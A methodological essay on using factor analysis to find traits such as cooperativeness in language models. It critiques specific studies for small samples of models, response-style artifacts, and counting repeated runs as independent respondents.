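Plisiecki and colleagues ran one of the broadest analyses with models as rows. Their questionnaires covered personality, emotion regulation, values, mental health and well-being. Each request contained one statement, the instructions and the answer scale, and the model, sampled at a temperature of 1.0, had to reply with a single number. A neutral prompt did not specify who was answering. A second prompt asked the model to answer as a typical human, and a third asked it to answer as itself, using "functional analogs" of human experience.

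They first ran a factor analysis on the answers to each questionnaire, or a principal component analysis if complete rows did not outnumber the items. From each analysis they kept one score per model, taken from the first dimension. They then ran a principal component analysis on the resulting table of 50 models by 45 questionnaire scores. The first component explained 47.1 percent of the variance, the second 12.0 percent and the third 6.8 percent. Thirty-two of the 45 questionnaires correlated with the first component at more than 0.50 in absolute value, including an empathy questionnaire at 0.946 and a mindfulness questionnaire at 0.938.

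Scores on this component ranged from −10.34 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Pro to 8.05 for Command R7B, a small model from Cohere. Closely related models also scored far apart. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, almost 12 points above GPT-5.4-Pro, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54. Each gap covers more than 60 percent of the full range. For this trait, a shared developer is a weak sign of similarity, and treating each developer as one unit would discard real differences. The gaps also fit badly with the gradual drift that Felsenstein's contrasts assume. Two pairs are too few to establish how much of the variance lies between developers, but an intraclass correlation over all 50 scores would measure that share. Plisiecki and colleagues leave open which differences in training or deployment caused the gaps. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro shared weights and differed only in reasoning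 effort, they would be one model under the definition used here.

They named the component the "Pinocchio dimension" and interpreted it as mainly reflecting how readily a model claims inner experience and how it responds to statements that make the speaker look good. Several analyses support this interpretation. Models disagreed less when they answered as a typical human. A score that gave more weight to the statements where disagreement dropped the most had a correlation of 0.864 with the component. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis also rated 300 statements for six properties. Among the 289 usable statements, those rated higher for inner-life content had higher correlations with the component, and those rated higher for social desirability had lower ones, after adjustment for the other ratings. All six ratings explained only 22.1 percent of the variation between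 statements.

Some of the remainder may be an artifact of answer scales. Seven of the ten statements with the most negative correlations come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, whose published form uses 1 for "very true for me" and 4 for "very false for me". If the researchers kept that order, a high number means disagreement, and the signs of these correlations are the reverse of what they seem. Reversing a whole questionnaire doesn't change the 47.1 percent, but it makes the component harder to interpret.

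The two-stage scoring calls for more caution. If a response style, such as readiness to claim feelings, affects the answers to most questionnaires, it will often be the dimension that separates models most within each one. The first stage then keeps that dimension and drops whatever else the questionnaires measure, so the 45 scores used in the second stage mostly reflect the same style. The HEXACO inventory, for instance, is designed to measure six personality traits, but the one dimension kept from it explained 28.9 percent of the variance in its answers. Plisiecki and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction omits other dimensions and state that the 47.1 percent figure refers to the questionnaire scores, not the raw answers.

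Results from their own instruments hint that style matters. The first factor of Gavagai, a questionnaire from the paper "A valid and reliable measure of nothing", explained 27.9 percent of the variance in models' answers, about as much as the first factor of a questionnaire on emotion regulation (28.7 percent). Scoring each questionnaire by its published key, with one column per subscale, would test whether the component depends on the method.

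Some columns are also based on little data. Only nine models answered every item of an anxiety inventory with 39 usable items, so the weights applied to all 50 models came from those nine. For a questionnaire on coping, 48 of the 50 scores were missing, and the researchers replaced them with zeros. Individual answers were also noisy. When the same prompt appeared twice, models gave the same number 70.5 percent of the time. Averages over 35 repeated statements were much steadier, with a correlation of 0.915 between the two rounds.

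The published intervals around the models' scores come from resampling the questionnaires while keeping the same 50 models. They measure how much each score depends on the choice of questionnaires, but don't test whether 50 other models would produce the same component. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the component arises in post-training, as companies train models to be agreeable and to avoid posing as human. They doubt that companies aim for a particular score on it, because scores vary among models from the same provider.

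### A component that follows one developer

In Epoch AI's analysis of ability tests, the second component tracked which developer made a model. Epoch AI used benchmarks from 2023 onward and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so Epoch AI called it general capability. The second was borderline under parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics.

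A colleague of the analyst recognized the pattern as Claude, Anthropic's model series. The five highest-scoring models on the component were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Versions of the same model also counted as separate rows, so two dated releases of Claude Sonnet 3.5 are in the top five and two of GPT-4o are in the bottom five. The component may reflect a real difference in priorities, since Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding. But as evidence about models in general, it is close to a single comparison between two companies, like the one between families A and B above. If developers also differ in how cooperative their models are, a table of games could yield a similar factor, and leaving out one developer's models would reveal it.

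Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. One underlying ability may drive performance on all tasks, or developers may improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Either would produce the same correlations. Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic's investment in coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A general factor of cooperation among models could be explained in the same two ways. It could reflect a single disposition, or companies could be training separately for fairness, generosity and trust, with some putting more effort into all three than others.

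## Estimating factors from a few dozen models

A common factor among models can also easily arise by chance in a table with only 25 or 50 rows. Personality researchers can reduce this problem by recruiting more respondents, but researchers studying distinct models can test only those that developers have released, many of which are related.

### One correlation from 25 models

Suppose that 25 models play the public goods game and the dictator game, and the two columns correlate at 0.40. Even if the models are independent draws from a larger population, the correlation in that population could be quite different. The usual way to calculate the margin of error is Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into

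z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The sampling error of z is close to normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 3) for N models. Here z is 0.424 and its standard deviation is 1/√22, or 0.213. Moving 1.96 standard deviations in each direction gives 0.006 and 0.842, which convert back to a 95 percent interval of 0.01 to 0.69 for the correlation. Generosity in one game could be almost unrelated to generosity in the other, or strongly related.

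| Independent models | 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 15 | −0.14 to 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.01 to 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.14 to 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 |
| 400 | 0.31 to 0.48 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many models.

Ten games give 45 pairwise correlations. With 25 models, a correlation must reach about 0.40 in either direction to be significant at the 5 percent level, and if the games were unrelated, about two of the 45 would reach it by chance. A true correlation of 0.40 has only about an even chance of being significant in a study of 25 models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) estimates that raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 50 models.

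### More behaviors than models

With only two models, every pair of games correlates at exactly 1 or −1, because a straight line passes through any two points. One component then explains all the variance, whatever the games are. Each additional model allows one more independent direction of variation. The number of these directions is the rank of the correlation matrix, which is at most N − 1 for N models because subtracting each game's mean removes one direction.

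When a study has fewer models than statements, some eigenvalues of the statements' correlation matrix must be zero. Contreras asked 25 models to rate 240 statements about themselves. The correlation matrix computed from the models' average ratings has a rank of at most 24, so at least 216 of its 240 eigenvalues are zero. The eigenvalues must sum to 240, so the other 24 average 10. An old rule of thumb keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Here it would keep all 24 factors even if the ratings were random numbers.

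Maximum likelihood, the standard method of estimating a factor model, doesn't work on a matrix with zero eigenvalues because the matrix has no inverse. Preacher and MacCallum (2002), in *Exploratory Factor Analysis in Behavior Genetics Research*, note that without maximum likelihood, researchers also lose the chi-square test of fit and the fit measures based on it, which help them decide how many factors to keep. Least-squares methods still work on such a matrix, but they will produce 1,200 loadings for five factors and 240 statements without any warning that 25 models are too few to determine them.

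### How large a component noise can make

The first component is the direction along which the rows differ most. In a finite table, chance always makes some directions look longer than others, and the analysis picks the longest. Random matrix theory gives the size of the effect. If a table has p columns of unrelated noise and N independent rows, and both numbers are fairly large, the eigenvalues of its correlation matrix extend up to about

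(1 + √(p/N))²

This upper limit is the noise edge. Dividing it by p gives the share of variance that a component can explain by chance, which simplifies to (1/√p + 1/√N)².

With ten games and 25 models, noise alone can produce a first eigenvalue of up to (1 + √(10/25))² ≈ 2.7, which is 27 percent of the variance. If all ten games correlated at 0.20, the first eigenvalue in an unlimited sample would be 2.8, barely above that limit.

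| Columns | Independent models | Noise edge | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 10 | 50 | 2.1 | 21% |
| 45 | 50 | 3.8 | 8% |
| 45 | 15 | 7.5 | 17% |
| 240 | 25 | 16.8 | 7% |

The formula is approximate for tables this small. The largest noise eigenvalue usually falls a little below the edge, and sometimes above it.

In a study of 50 models and 45 questionnaires, Plisiecki and colleagues found a first component that explained 47.1 percent of the variance. Two of the rows apply to this study. With 50 independent models, the first component would explain about 8 percent of the variance from noise alone. If the sample carries only as much information as 15 independent models, roughly one per developer, that figure could rise to about 17 percent. By the same formula, it would reach 47 percent only if the 50 models were equivalent to three or four independent ones.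 A shared response style could plausibly explain the component, but chance could not.

The smaller components are less secure. The first component explains 47.1 percent of the variance, which leaves 52.9 percent and lowers the noise edge for the other components in proportion, to about 4.5 percent with 50 independent models and about 9 percent with 15. The second component, at 12.0 percent, exceeds both thresholds. The third, at 6.8 percent, exceeds the noise edge only if the 50 models carry as much information as at least 23 or so independent ones.

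### When a small sample is enough

Textbook authors have recommended minimum samples for factor analysis ranging from 100 to 250 or more. In *Sample Size in Factor Analysis*, MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues (1999) argued that no single minimum fits every study, because the sample a study needs depends on the variables it measures. In any sample, the parts of different behaviors that the factors don't explain correlate slightly by chance, and the analysis treats these correlations as if the factors had caused them.

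Chance correlations between the unexplained parts of two games distort the correlation table less when the games' communalities are high. Each chance correlation is multiplied by the weights of both unexplained parts before it enters the table. If both games have a communality of 0.8, the product of the weights is 0.2, so only a fifth of the chance correlation enters the table. If both communalities are 0.3, the product is 0.7, so 70% of it does.

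MacCallum and colleagues tested how sample size affects estimated factors by drawing samples of 60, 100, 200 and 400 from artificial populations with known factors. They compared the estimated loadings with the true ones and counted a congruence of 0.92 or more as good. Samples of 60 gave good results when 10 or 20 variables measured three factors and the communalities were either all between 0.6 and 0.8 or spread between 0.2 and 0.8. When all the communalities were between 0.2 and 0.4, samples of 60 were too small. With 20 variables, seven factors and low communalities, only 4.1 percent of the samples of 60 produced a valid solution. In the rest, the calculation failed to converge or gave impossible results such as a negative variance.

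From these results, MacCallum and colleagues estimated that communalities around 0.5 require 100 to 200 cases if each factor has plenty of variables. They estimated that low communalities require at least 300 cases when each factor has three or four variables, and well over 500 when there are many weak factors. They warned against large, diverse sets of questionnaire items, which tend to have low communalities.

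Their smallest sample was 60, and studies of models often have fewer rows. Preacher and MacCallum studied samples as small as 10 for a very similar problem in behavior genetics. Behavior geneticists compare inbred strains of laboratory animals, often fewer than 30. They test many animals per strain and factor-analyze the strain averages, so a strain corresponds to a model and its animals correspond to runs. The averages are highly reliable, and communalities are typically above 0.8.

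Preacher and MacCallum simulated samples of 10, 20, 30 and 50 strains with communalities between 0.8 and 0.9, using 10, 25 or 40 variables and two or four factors. They recovered the true factors well in most conditions, but recovery dropped sharply below about 20 strains. Sample size accounted for 51 percent of the variation in congruence with the true factors and the number of factors for 29 percent, while the number of variables hardly mattered. In *Exploratory Factor Analysis With Small Sample Sizes*, de Winter, Dodou and Wieringa (2009) also found that samples well below 50 can be enough if loadings are high, factors are few and variables are many.

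A study of 25 or 30 models could meet these conditions, but reliable columns do not guarantee it. Averaging over many runs removes random variation from a model's score in the dictator game, but not effects specific to that game, such as a trained habit of splitting any sum equally. A column can therefore be almost perfectly reliable and still have a communality of 0.3. The simulations by MacCallum and colleagues and by Preacher and MacCallum also assumed independent rows, and the analysts knew the correct number of factors in advance.

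### Making a few dozen models go further

The easiest remedy is to analyze fewer columns and measure each one better. This works well with language models because a researcher can run every game hundreds of times and average several versions of it, with different stakes or group sizes, into one column. For 25 models, ten such columns and one or two factors would be a reasonable design, but two hundred single questions and five factors would not.

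Parallel analysis replaces the noise edge with a threshold computed from random tables built to resemble the actual one. The random tables must match the real table in both the number of independent units and the family structure. If the real table has 15 runs for each of 25 models and the random tables have 375 independent rows, the threshold is far too low.

Regularization accepts some bias in return for more stable estimates. The simplest version moves the correlation matrix R part of the way toward I, the matrix for unrelated columns, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

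R* = (1 − w)R + wI

Shrinkage averages the correlation matrix with the identity matrix, giving the identity matrix a weight of w. If w is 0.2, a correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.32 and no eigenvalue can be smaller than 0.2, so the matrix has an inverse even if the games outnumber the models. Standard formulas give a value for w based on the data.

Bayesian estimation also shrinks the estimates, but the researcher must first state an assumption about likely values, called a prior. Suppose the prior for z centers on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, which puts most true correlations between about −0.5 and 0.5. The observed 0.40 from 25 models then becomes an estimate of 0.27, with a 95 percent interval of −0.06 to 0.55. With so few models, the choice of prior can decide the outcome. A researcher looking for the human cooperative phenotype in language models could take the prior from correlations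 between games in human studies. This would pull the estimates toward the human pattern regardless of how the models played, so a positive finding is more convincing with a prior centered on zero.

Resampling whole families measures how much the result depends on which developers are in the sample. The researcher draws developers at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, and keeps all the models of each developer drawn. The researcher then repeats the factor analysis, matches the new factors to the original ones and records the loadings. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the values recorded for each loading form an interval. The method works better for estimating the uncertainty of loadings than of the number of factors, because developers drawn more than once add duplicate rows, which lower the rank and enlarge the leading eigenvalues.

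The last remedy is to ask a narrower question and to fix it before collecting data. With 25 models, it is hard to determine what factors there are, but much easier to test whether ten particular games share a positive common factor, because that test can combine all 45 correlations between the games. If the games are unrelated, each correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.20, but the standard deviation of their average is only about 0.03, so an average of 0.06 is enough for significance. If every pair of games truly correlates at 0.20, a test of the average will detect this in well over nine out of ten studies with 25 independent models, while a test of one pair will detect it in about one out of six.

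The researcher must preregister which end of each column counts as cooperative. The choice is not obvious for rejecting a low offer in the ultimatum game, which punishes unfairness but leaves both players with nothing. A positive average also does not establish a common factor, because a cluster of three or four related games could produce it. Predicting each game from the other nine would show whether the pattern extends to all ten.

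The traditional alternative, a likelihood-ratio test of whether one factor fits the data, is a poor choice with so few models. Schönemann, in *Power as a function of communality in factor analysis* (online 2013), examined a claim that this test has considerable power with only 10 cases. The simulation behind the claim used average communalities far higher than any in a review of 20 years of factor-analytic work. With realistic communalities, the test at 30 cases rejected a wrong model hardly more often than it would reject a correct one, and its power was still low at 100. A test result that one factor fits data from 25 AI models is therefore little evidence against a second factor.

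### Twenty-five models describe themselves

Contreras's study used several of these remedies on data with far more items than models. Earlier studies had given models personality tests written for people, and the answers had predicted behavior poorly. Contreras suspected that the human vocabulary was at fault and wrote 300 new items about habits specific to chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. In 240 of the items, models rated a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The other 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times at a temperature of 1.0, each time in a new conversation.

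Contreras preregistered the study and divided the runs in half, using runs 1 to 15 to find the factors and runs 16 to 30 to confirm them. Each row was one run of one model, weighted by 1/15 so that each model counted once. Parallel analysis, the preregistered rule for choosing the number of factors, gave 19. Contreras judged most of these to be small artifacts of method, compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five. These five explained 31.2 percent of the variance. Of the 240 statements, 100 met the criteria for the final questionnaire.

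| Factor | Statements kept | What a high score is meant to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | Adapts to the user, structures answers, engages |
| Deference | 26 | Stays in scope, withholds judgment |
| Guardedness | 16 | Refuses ambiguous requests, shows caution |
| Boldness | 10 | Original, confident, opinionated |
| Verbosity | 19 | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers |

The 19 factors may be explained more simply by stable differences between the 25 models than by artifacts of method. If the random tables had 375 independent rows, the largest eigenvalue expected from noise with 240 columns would be only 3.2. Twenty-five models can differ in at most 24 directions, and stable differences between them would exceed that threshold in most of those directions, whether or not they reflected traits. The comparison that led to five factors started at five, but with so few models,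 it should also have tested two, three and four.

The noise calculation is also a reason for caution about the five factors. In a table of 25 models and 240 columns of pure noise, the first five components would explain about 30 percent of the variance. This is only loosely comparable to Contreras's 31.2 percent, because the table of runs also contains random variation within each model, which reduces the share of variance that noise between models could explain.

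The factor model fit poorly in confirmatory tests. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a model fits than one in which all columns are unrelated, with 1 as a perfect score. The preregistered criterion was a CFI above 0.90. The stricter test, which ties each statement to a single factor, reached 0.528, and a looser version, which lets statements load on several factors, reached 0.646. Both versions met the criterion for a second measure, a root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) below 0.08. Contreras notes that the CFI tends to fall as factors gain more statements, and a version shortened to 30 statements reached 0.813. This was still below the criterion, so Contreras relies on replication instead.

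The factors were very similar in the two halves, with a Tucker's congruence of at least 0.957 for every factor. An analysis of the 25 models' average ratings, which removes variation between runs, reproduced the factors with congruences of at least 0.990. Because both halves contain the same 25 models, these checks cannot show that the factors would generalize to a new sample of models, although Contreras presents them as evidence that they would.

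Suppose the 25 models had no traits, only a random but permanent opinion on each of the 240 statements. Runs 1 to 15 and runs 16 to 30 would then contain the same random opinions, and factor analyses of the two halves would find nearly the same accidental patterns. High congruence between the halves therefore shows that 15 runs are enough to measure these models' answers. To learn whether other models have the same factors, a researcher has to divide the models rather than the runs. With 25 models, that leaves 12 or 13 per half, below the point where factor recovery dropped sharply in Preacher and MacCallum's simulations.

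Leaving out one developer at a time comes closer to such a test. Contreras repeated the analysis 17 times, rotated each result toward the original solution and measured congruence. In the typical refit, even the least stable factor had a congruence of 0.981. But a refit that omits a developer with one model still uses 24 of the same 25 models, and the rotation also favors agreement. Omitting any of the three developers with the most models had a larger effect. The least stable factor fell to 0.806 without Anthropic's three models and to 0.839 without Google's three. Without OpenAI's four, verbosity fell to 0.611, far below any usual threshold for calling two factors the same. Contreras accepts that removing so much of the sample disturbs the structure and does not claim that the five factors are independent of this set of models.

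The content of the factors is better evidence that they are not pure noise. Contreras had written the statements under 12 headings, with 20 under each. By chance, one or two of the 16 guardedness statements would come from the heading on refusals, but six do. Five of the ten boldness statements come from the heading on creativity, compared with about one expected by chance.

The scoring directions suggest that the factors may partly measure acquiescence, a general readiness to agree or disagree, as well as the content of the statements. All 29 responsiveness statements and all 26 deference statements raise a model's score when it disagrees with them, while all 16 guardedness statements and all ten boldness statements raise the score when it agrees. Some statements on the same factor contradict each other. A model gains boldness points for agreeing that it speaks plainly without qualifications,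 and also for agreeing that it adds reminders that individual cases differ. It gains responsiveness points for denying that it treats instructions as a starting point, and also for denying that it follows them exactly. Contreras mentions that acquiescence may have inflated the questionnaire's internal consistency.

Contreras then tested whether the self-descriptions matched behavior. Each model answered 20 everyday requests five times, which produced 2,500 responses. The requests left room for the models to be cautious, wordy or original without asking them to be. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on the five traits. Three language models rated all 2,500 between them, and none rated responses from its own developer's models. The two groups of raters agreed moderately about the models, with an average correlation of 0.51.

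The correlation between models' self-reports and human ratings averaged only 0.09 over the five factors, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.18. Human ratings were most reliable for guardedness, yet their correlation with self-reported guardedness was −0.14. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was slightly below average in self-reported guardedness but 1.92 standard deviations above average in human ratings. Noise in the human ratings explains little of the weak correlations, because correcting for it left four of the five between −0.18 and 0.26. Self-reported verbosity also did not predict how many words a model wrote (r = 0.12).

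The models' rankings also depended on question format, since scenario items and agreement statements written for the same heading ranked them in unrelated ways (average correlation −0.067). A study of cooperation should therefore use choices made in games as its variables, because a factor found in models' descriptions of their own cooperation could be stable and still have little to do with how they play.

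Language models were also unreliable substitutes for the human raters. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant on a single uncorrected test (p = 0.042). A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against other models would have judged the responsiveness factor valid.

Verbosity was the only factor on which self-description and human ratings appeared to agree, with a correlation of 0.40. With 25 models, Fisher's formula gives an interval of 0.01 to 0.69 for that correlation. Contreras resampled the models and obtained a wider interval, −0.18 to 0.70, but this method still treats the four OpenAI models as unrelated.

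## Repeated runs of one model

Repeating a question is easy, so a table of only 25 models can be based on thousands of runs. The runs make each model's scores more accurate, but they do not increase the number of models. Some studies nevertheless treat the runs of one model as a population of individuals.

### What varies between runs

When its weights, prompt and settings are fixed, a model has a fixed probability of cooperating in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, say 60 percent. Each run is one random draw with that probability. If the model reasons in writing first, the reasoning also varies from run to run, but the overall probability of cooperation stays the same. A hundred runs estimate that probability to within about five percentage points and give no information about any other model.

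For seven of the 25 models Contreras tested, the provider also disclosed the probability of each possible answer. Averages calculated from these probabilities correlated at 0.999 with averages over the runs. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that a researcher who can read the probabilities does not need repeated runs when the model answers without reasoning first.

### How many runs a score needs

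Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences between units. In an invented example, the true cooperation rates of a set of models average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.22, so the variance between models is 0.0484. A single choice, scored 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, has a sampling variance of 0.25 when the true rate is 0.5. Averaging n runs divides that by n:

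reliability = 0.0484 / (0.0484 + 0.25/n)

Noise of this kind weakens correlations. In 1904 Charles Spearman showed that the observed correlation between two measures, x and y, is on average their true correlation multiplied by √(reliability of x × reliability of y). The last column of the table applies this formula to two equally noisy games whose true correlation is 0.60.

| Runs per model | Reliability | Expected correlation if the true one is 0.60 |
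|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The figures are slightly too low, because a model that cooperates 90 percent of the time varies less from run to run than one that cooperates half the time. Accounting for this raises the reliability to 0.55 for five runs and 0.88 for thirty.

The problem also affects factor analysis, because a game's communality shrinks in proportion to its reliability. A communality of 0.80 among the models' true averages would fall to 0.39 with five runs per model and 0.68 with thirty. Factors can be recovered well from a small sample of models only when communalities are high, so too few runs per model can obscure factors that the study could otherwise have recovered.

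Some games also need many more runs than others. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, so a large spread between models is realistic. On coordination, where players gain by matching choices, the standard deviation between models was only 6 percent of the mean. If models coordinated 80 percent of the time on average, thirty runs would give a reliability of about 0.30, and reaching 0.90 would take about 600. With thirty runs per game, coordination would load weakly on any factor, and a researcher could mistake the noise for evidence of a separate trait.

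Spearman's formula can also be used in reverse, dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities to estimate the correlation under perfect measurement. In the example with five runs, an observed 0.30 becomes about 0.60. When Contreras applied the correction to verbosity, the correlation between self-description and human ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.71. But the correction magnifies sampling error by the same factor as the correlation. Rescaling the resampled interval around the 0.40 gives −0.32 to 1.24, which extends past 1, the largest possible correlation.

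Plisiecki and colleagues kept the temperature at 1.0 because, they reasoned, random noise weakens the correlations between statements, so any shared structure that still appears is more credible. This is a fair argument that their large first component exists, but a weaker one for its exact loadings, because questionnaires with steadier answers will load more strongly for that reason alone.

Setting the temperature to zero would remove the noise, but Miller advises against it. At zero the model always gives its most probable answer, so a model that cooperates 45 percent of the time would score 0, and models that cooperate 55 and 95 percent of the time would both score 100. If the true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, this rounding would triple their variance. The scores would look perfectly reliable, but they would not measure how often the models cooperate in ordinary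 use.

### Counting runs as models

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) illustrates pseudo-replication (counting repeated measurements of one unit as independent units) with a million data packets from a single network simulation. The standard error calculated from the packets is tiny, even though the researcher has run only one experiment.

The formula for the effective sample size of related models also applies to repeated runs. Its denominator, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, is the *design effect* of the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Here n is the number of rows per model and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between models. With 25 models, 15 runs each and an intraclass correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.9 = 13.6, so the 375 rows are equivalent to 375/13.6, or about 28, independent ones. The 95 percent interval around a correlation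 of 0.40 is 0.31 to 0.48 if all 375 rows are treated as independent, but 0.03 to 0.67 with 28 rows.

The formula can mislead when the intraclass correlation is low. For the single cooperate-or-defect choices in the example above, the correlation is 0.16, which gives the 375 rows an effective sample size of about 115. This means that the rows estimate the overall cooperation rate about as precisely as one run from each of 115 different models would. But one run is a very poor measurement of a model, and the evidence about how models differ still comes from only 25 models.

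Intraclass correlations between repeated runs can be high. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), repeated answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, depending on the prompting method, so two answers gave only as much information as about 1.02 independent answers. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), a study of simulated mental health patients, drew 30 answers for each combination of model and demographic group and describes them as "not distinguishable individuals". Treating all 28,800 answers as interchangeable would have made the standard errors four to seven times too small. For one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), counting every generated answer would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

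Contreras weights each run by 1/15, so the 375 rows count as 25 observations, one for each model. When every model has the same number of runs, the weights leave the correlations and loadings unchanged and affect only the sample size used in the tests and measures of fit. If one model had 30 runs and another had 10, weights of 1/30 and 1/10 would also stop the first from counting three times as much as the second.

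Weighting does not remove the sampling noise inside each row. In the invented example, a true correlation of 0.60 would appear as about 0.10 in single runs, however they were weighted, but as 0.45 in averages over 15 runs, so averaging first is the better default. Noise that shrinks all the loadings by a similar amount leaves congruence unchanged, so the high congruence between Contreras's two analyses does not show that the noise is harmless.

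Standard errors that allow for grouping are another remedy, but they require many groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, puts the usual minimum at about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 models, a test designed to have a 5 percent false positive rate has a rate of 8 to 12 percent.

### Runs as a population

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, treated each model as a population. A language model learns from text by many people, so its answers might resemble samples from a population more than the answers of one average person. Like Sühr and colleagues, they also had a practical reason, which was that factor analysis needs more than one row of data.

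Researchers collected 401 responses from each of three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, to match the 401 people they recruited, of whom 365 passed the quality checks. The prompt did not assign a persona. Each request contained both questionnaires, the 60-item HEXACO and a 42-item scale of "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty, so each row of the data was one complete conversation. The researchers drew a new temperature between 0 and 1 for each request.

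Peereboom and colleagues left GPT-4 Turbo out of the factor analysis because some of its answers never varied. In all 401 responses, it rated every statement about sadistic cruelty "not at all like me". GPT-3.5 Turbo's and GPT-4's answers to the dark-trait scale failed a standard check of whether the statements share enough variance to factor. The six-factor structure expected for the HEXACO, a personality questionnaire, fit the human data only moderately (CFI 0.75). Fitting it to GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers produced impossible correlations above 1, and fitting it to GPT-4's answers never reached a solution. When the researchers let the data determine the factors, the first factor for both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements, those for which agreement lowers the trait score. The answers were apparently linked more by the statements' wording than by their content.

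Varying the temperature could itself have created correlations, so they collected another 401 responses from each model at each of ten fixed temperatures. These responses showed no sensible structure either.

These results are good evidence that the answers of these models, all now several generations old, do not vary from one conversation to the next the way people vary. Peereboom and colleagues also suggest that the traits may not exist in language models at all, but repeated runs of one model cannot settle that. A completely stable trait would produce no variation between runs. GPT-4 Turbo's answers on cruelty fit that pattern, although training a model never to admit to cruelty would have the same effect.

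They acknowledge that a model may be more like an individual, in which case they could not estimate its factors. They would still expect honesty to correlate negatively with the dark traits. Its correlation with psychopathy was −0.57 in people but +0.41 in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But this expectation assumes ergodicity, so the positive correlation does not show whether a model is more like an individual.

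In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) had five models each invent 1,000 students and fill in a 44-item questionnaire about study habits and motivation for each one. They requested ten students at a time, with names, countries, ages and fields of study, and told the model to make the profiles diverse and keep each student's answers consistent. Each row of data represents one invented student. These rows are closer to personas than to repeated runs because the students differ by design.

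| Model | Simulated students after cleaning | Factors kept by parallel analysis | CFI for the expected five factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 882 | 4 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 893 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Mistral Large | 606 | 5 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 984 | 6 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 965 | 7 | 0.71 |

No model reached the usual CFI criterion of 0.90, and a four-factor version fit no better. Vogelsmeier and colleagues judged the factors from Gemini and Claude the most plausible. In both, items on learning strategies, self-regulation and intrinsic interest merged into one broad factor, and test anxiety tended to go with low confidence. The differences in the number of factors may be partly an artifact of generating the 1,000 students in about 100 requests, because students in one request share a text. If answers within a request are related, a parallel analysis that treats the answers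 as independent may keep too many factors.

A factor in this table describes which study habits occur together in the students a model simulates. It can reflect real students, published research on the questionnaire, or the instruction to be consistent. Simulated respondents' answers also tend to be too consistent with each other. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the median correlation between questionnaire items was 0.36 for generative language models and 0.22 for 263 people.

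A researcher also has to check that the model itself produced the rows. Vogelsmeier and colleagues first requested the data through ordinary chat websites, which returned complete files within minutes. The study-habit scales in those files were unrelated to one another, and the researchers doubted that the underlying model had written the answers, so they switched to direct requests through the developers' programming interfaces.

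The same two designs are possible with economic games. If a model invents 1,000 players and fills in their choices, a "cooperation" factor reflects the behavior the model attributes to generous people. If the model plays all the games itself in each of 400 conversations, with the same prompt and temperature, the factor describes the model's own choices and arises only because later choices depend on earlier text. The model could be imitating its previous answer, or an early generous choice could establish a character that persists through the session. Randomizing the order of the games helps separate these explanations, because imitation should link neighboring games more strongly than distant ones, while a persistent character should link all the games about equally.

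## Prompt variants, and whether they reveal dispositions

Repeating a prompt measures a model's behavior under that prompt alone, so researchers must change the wording to see how behavior varies between prompts. Suppose the wordings that raise one model's contributions to the common pot also raise its giving in the dictator game, and a factor analysis of its prompt variants therefore yields a factor. The factor could reflect the model's disposition to cooperate, which strengthens or weakens as circumstances change. But it could also reflect only the wordings, if some of them would make almost any model more generous in every game.

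### Prompts as situations

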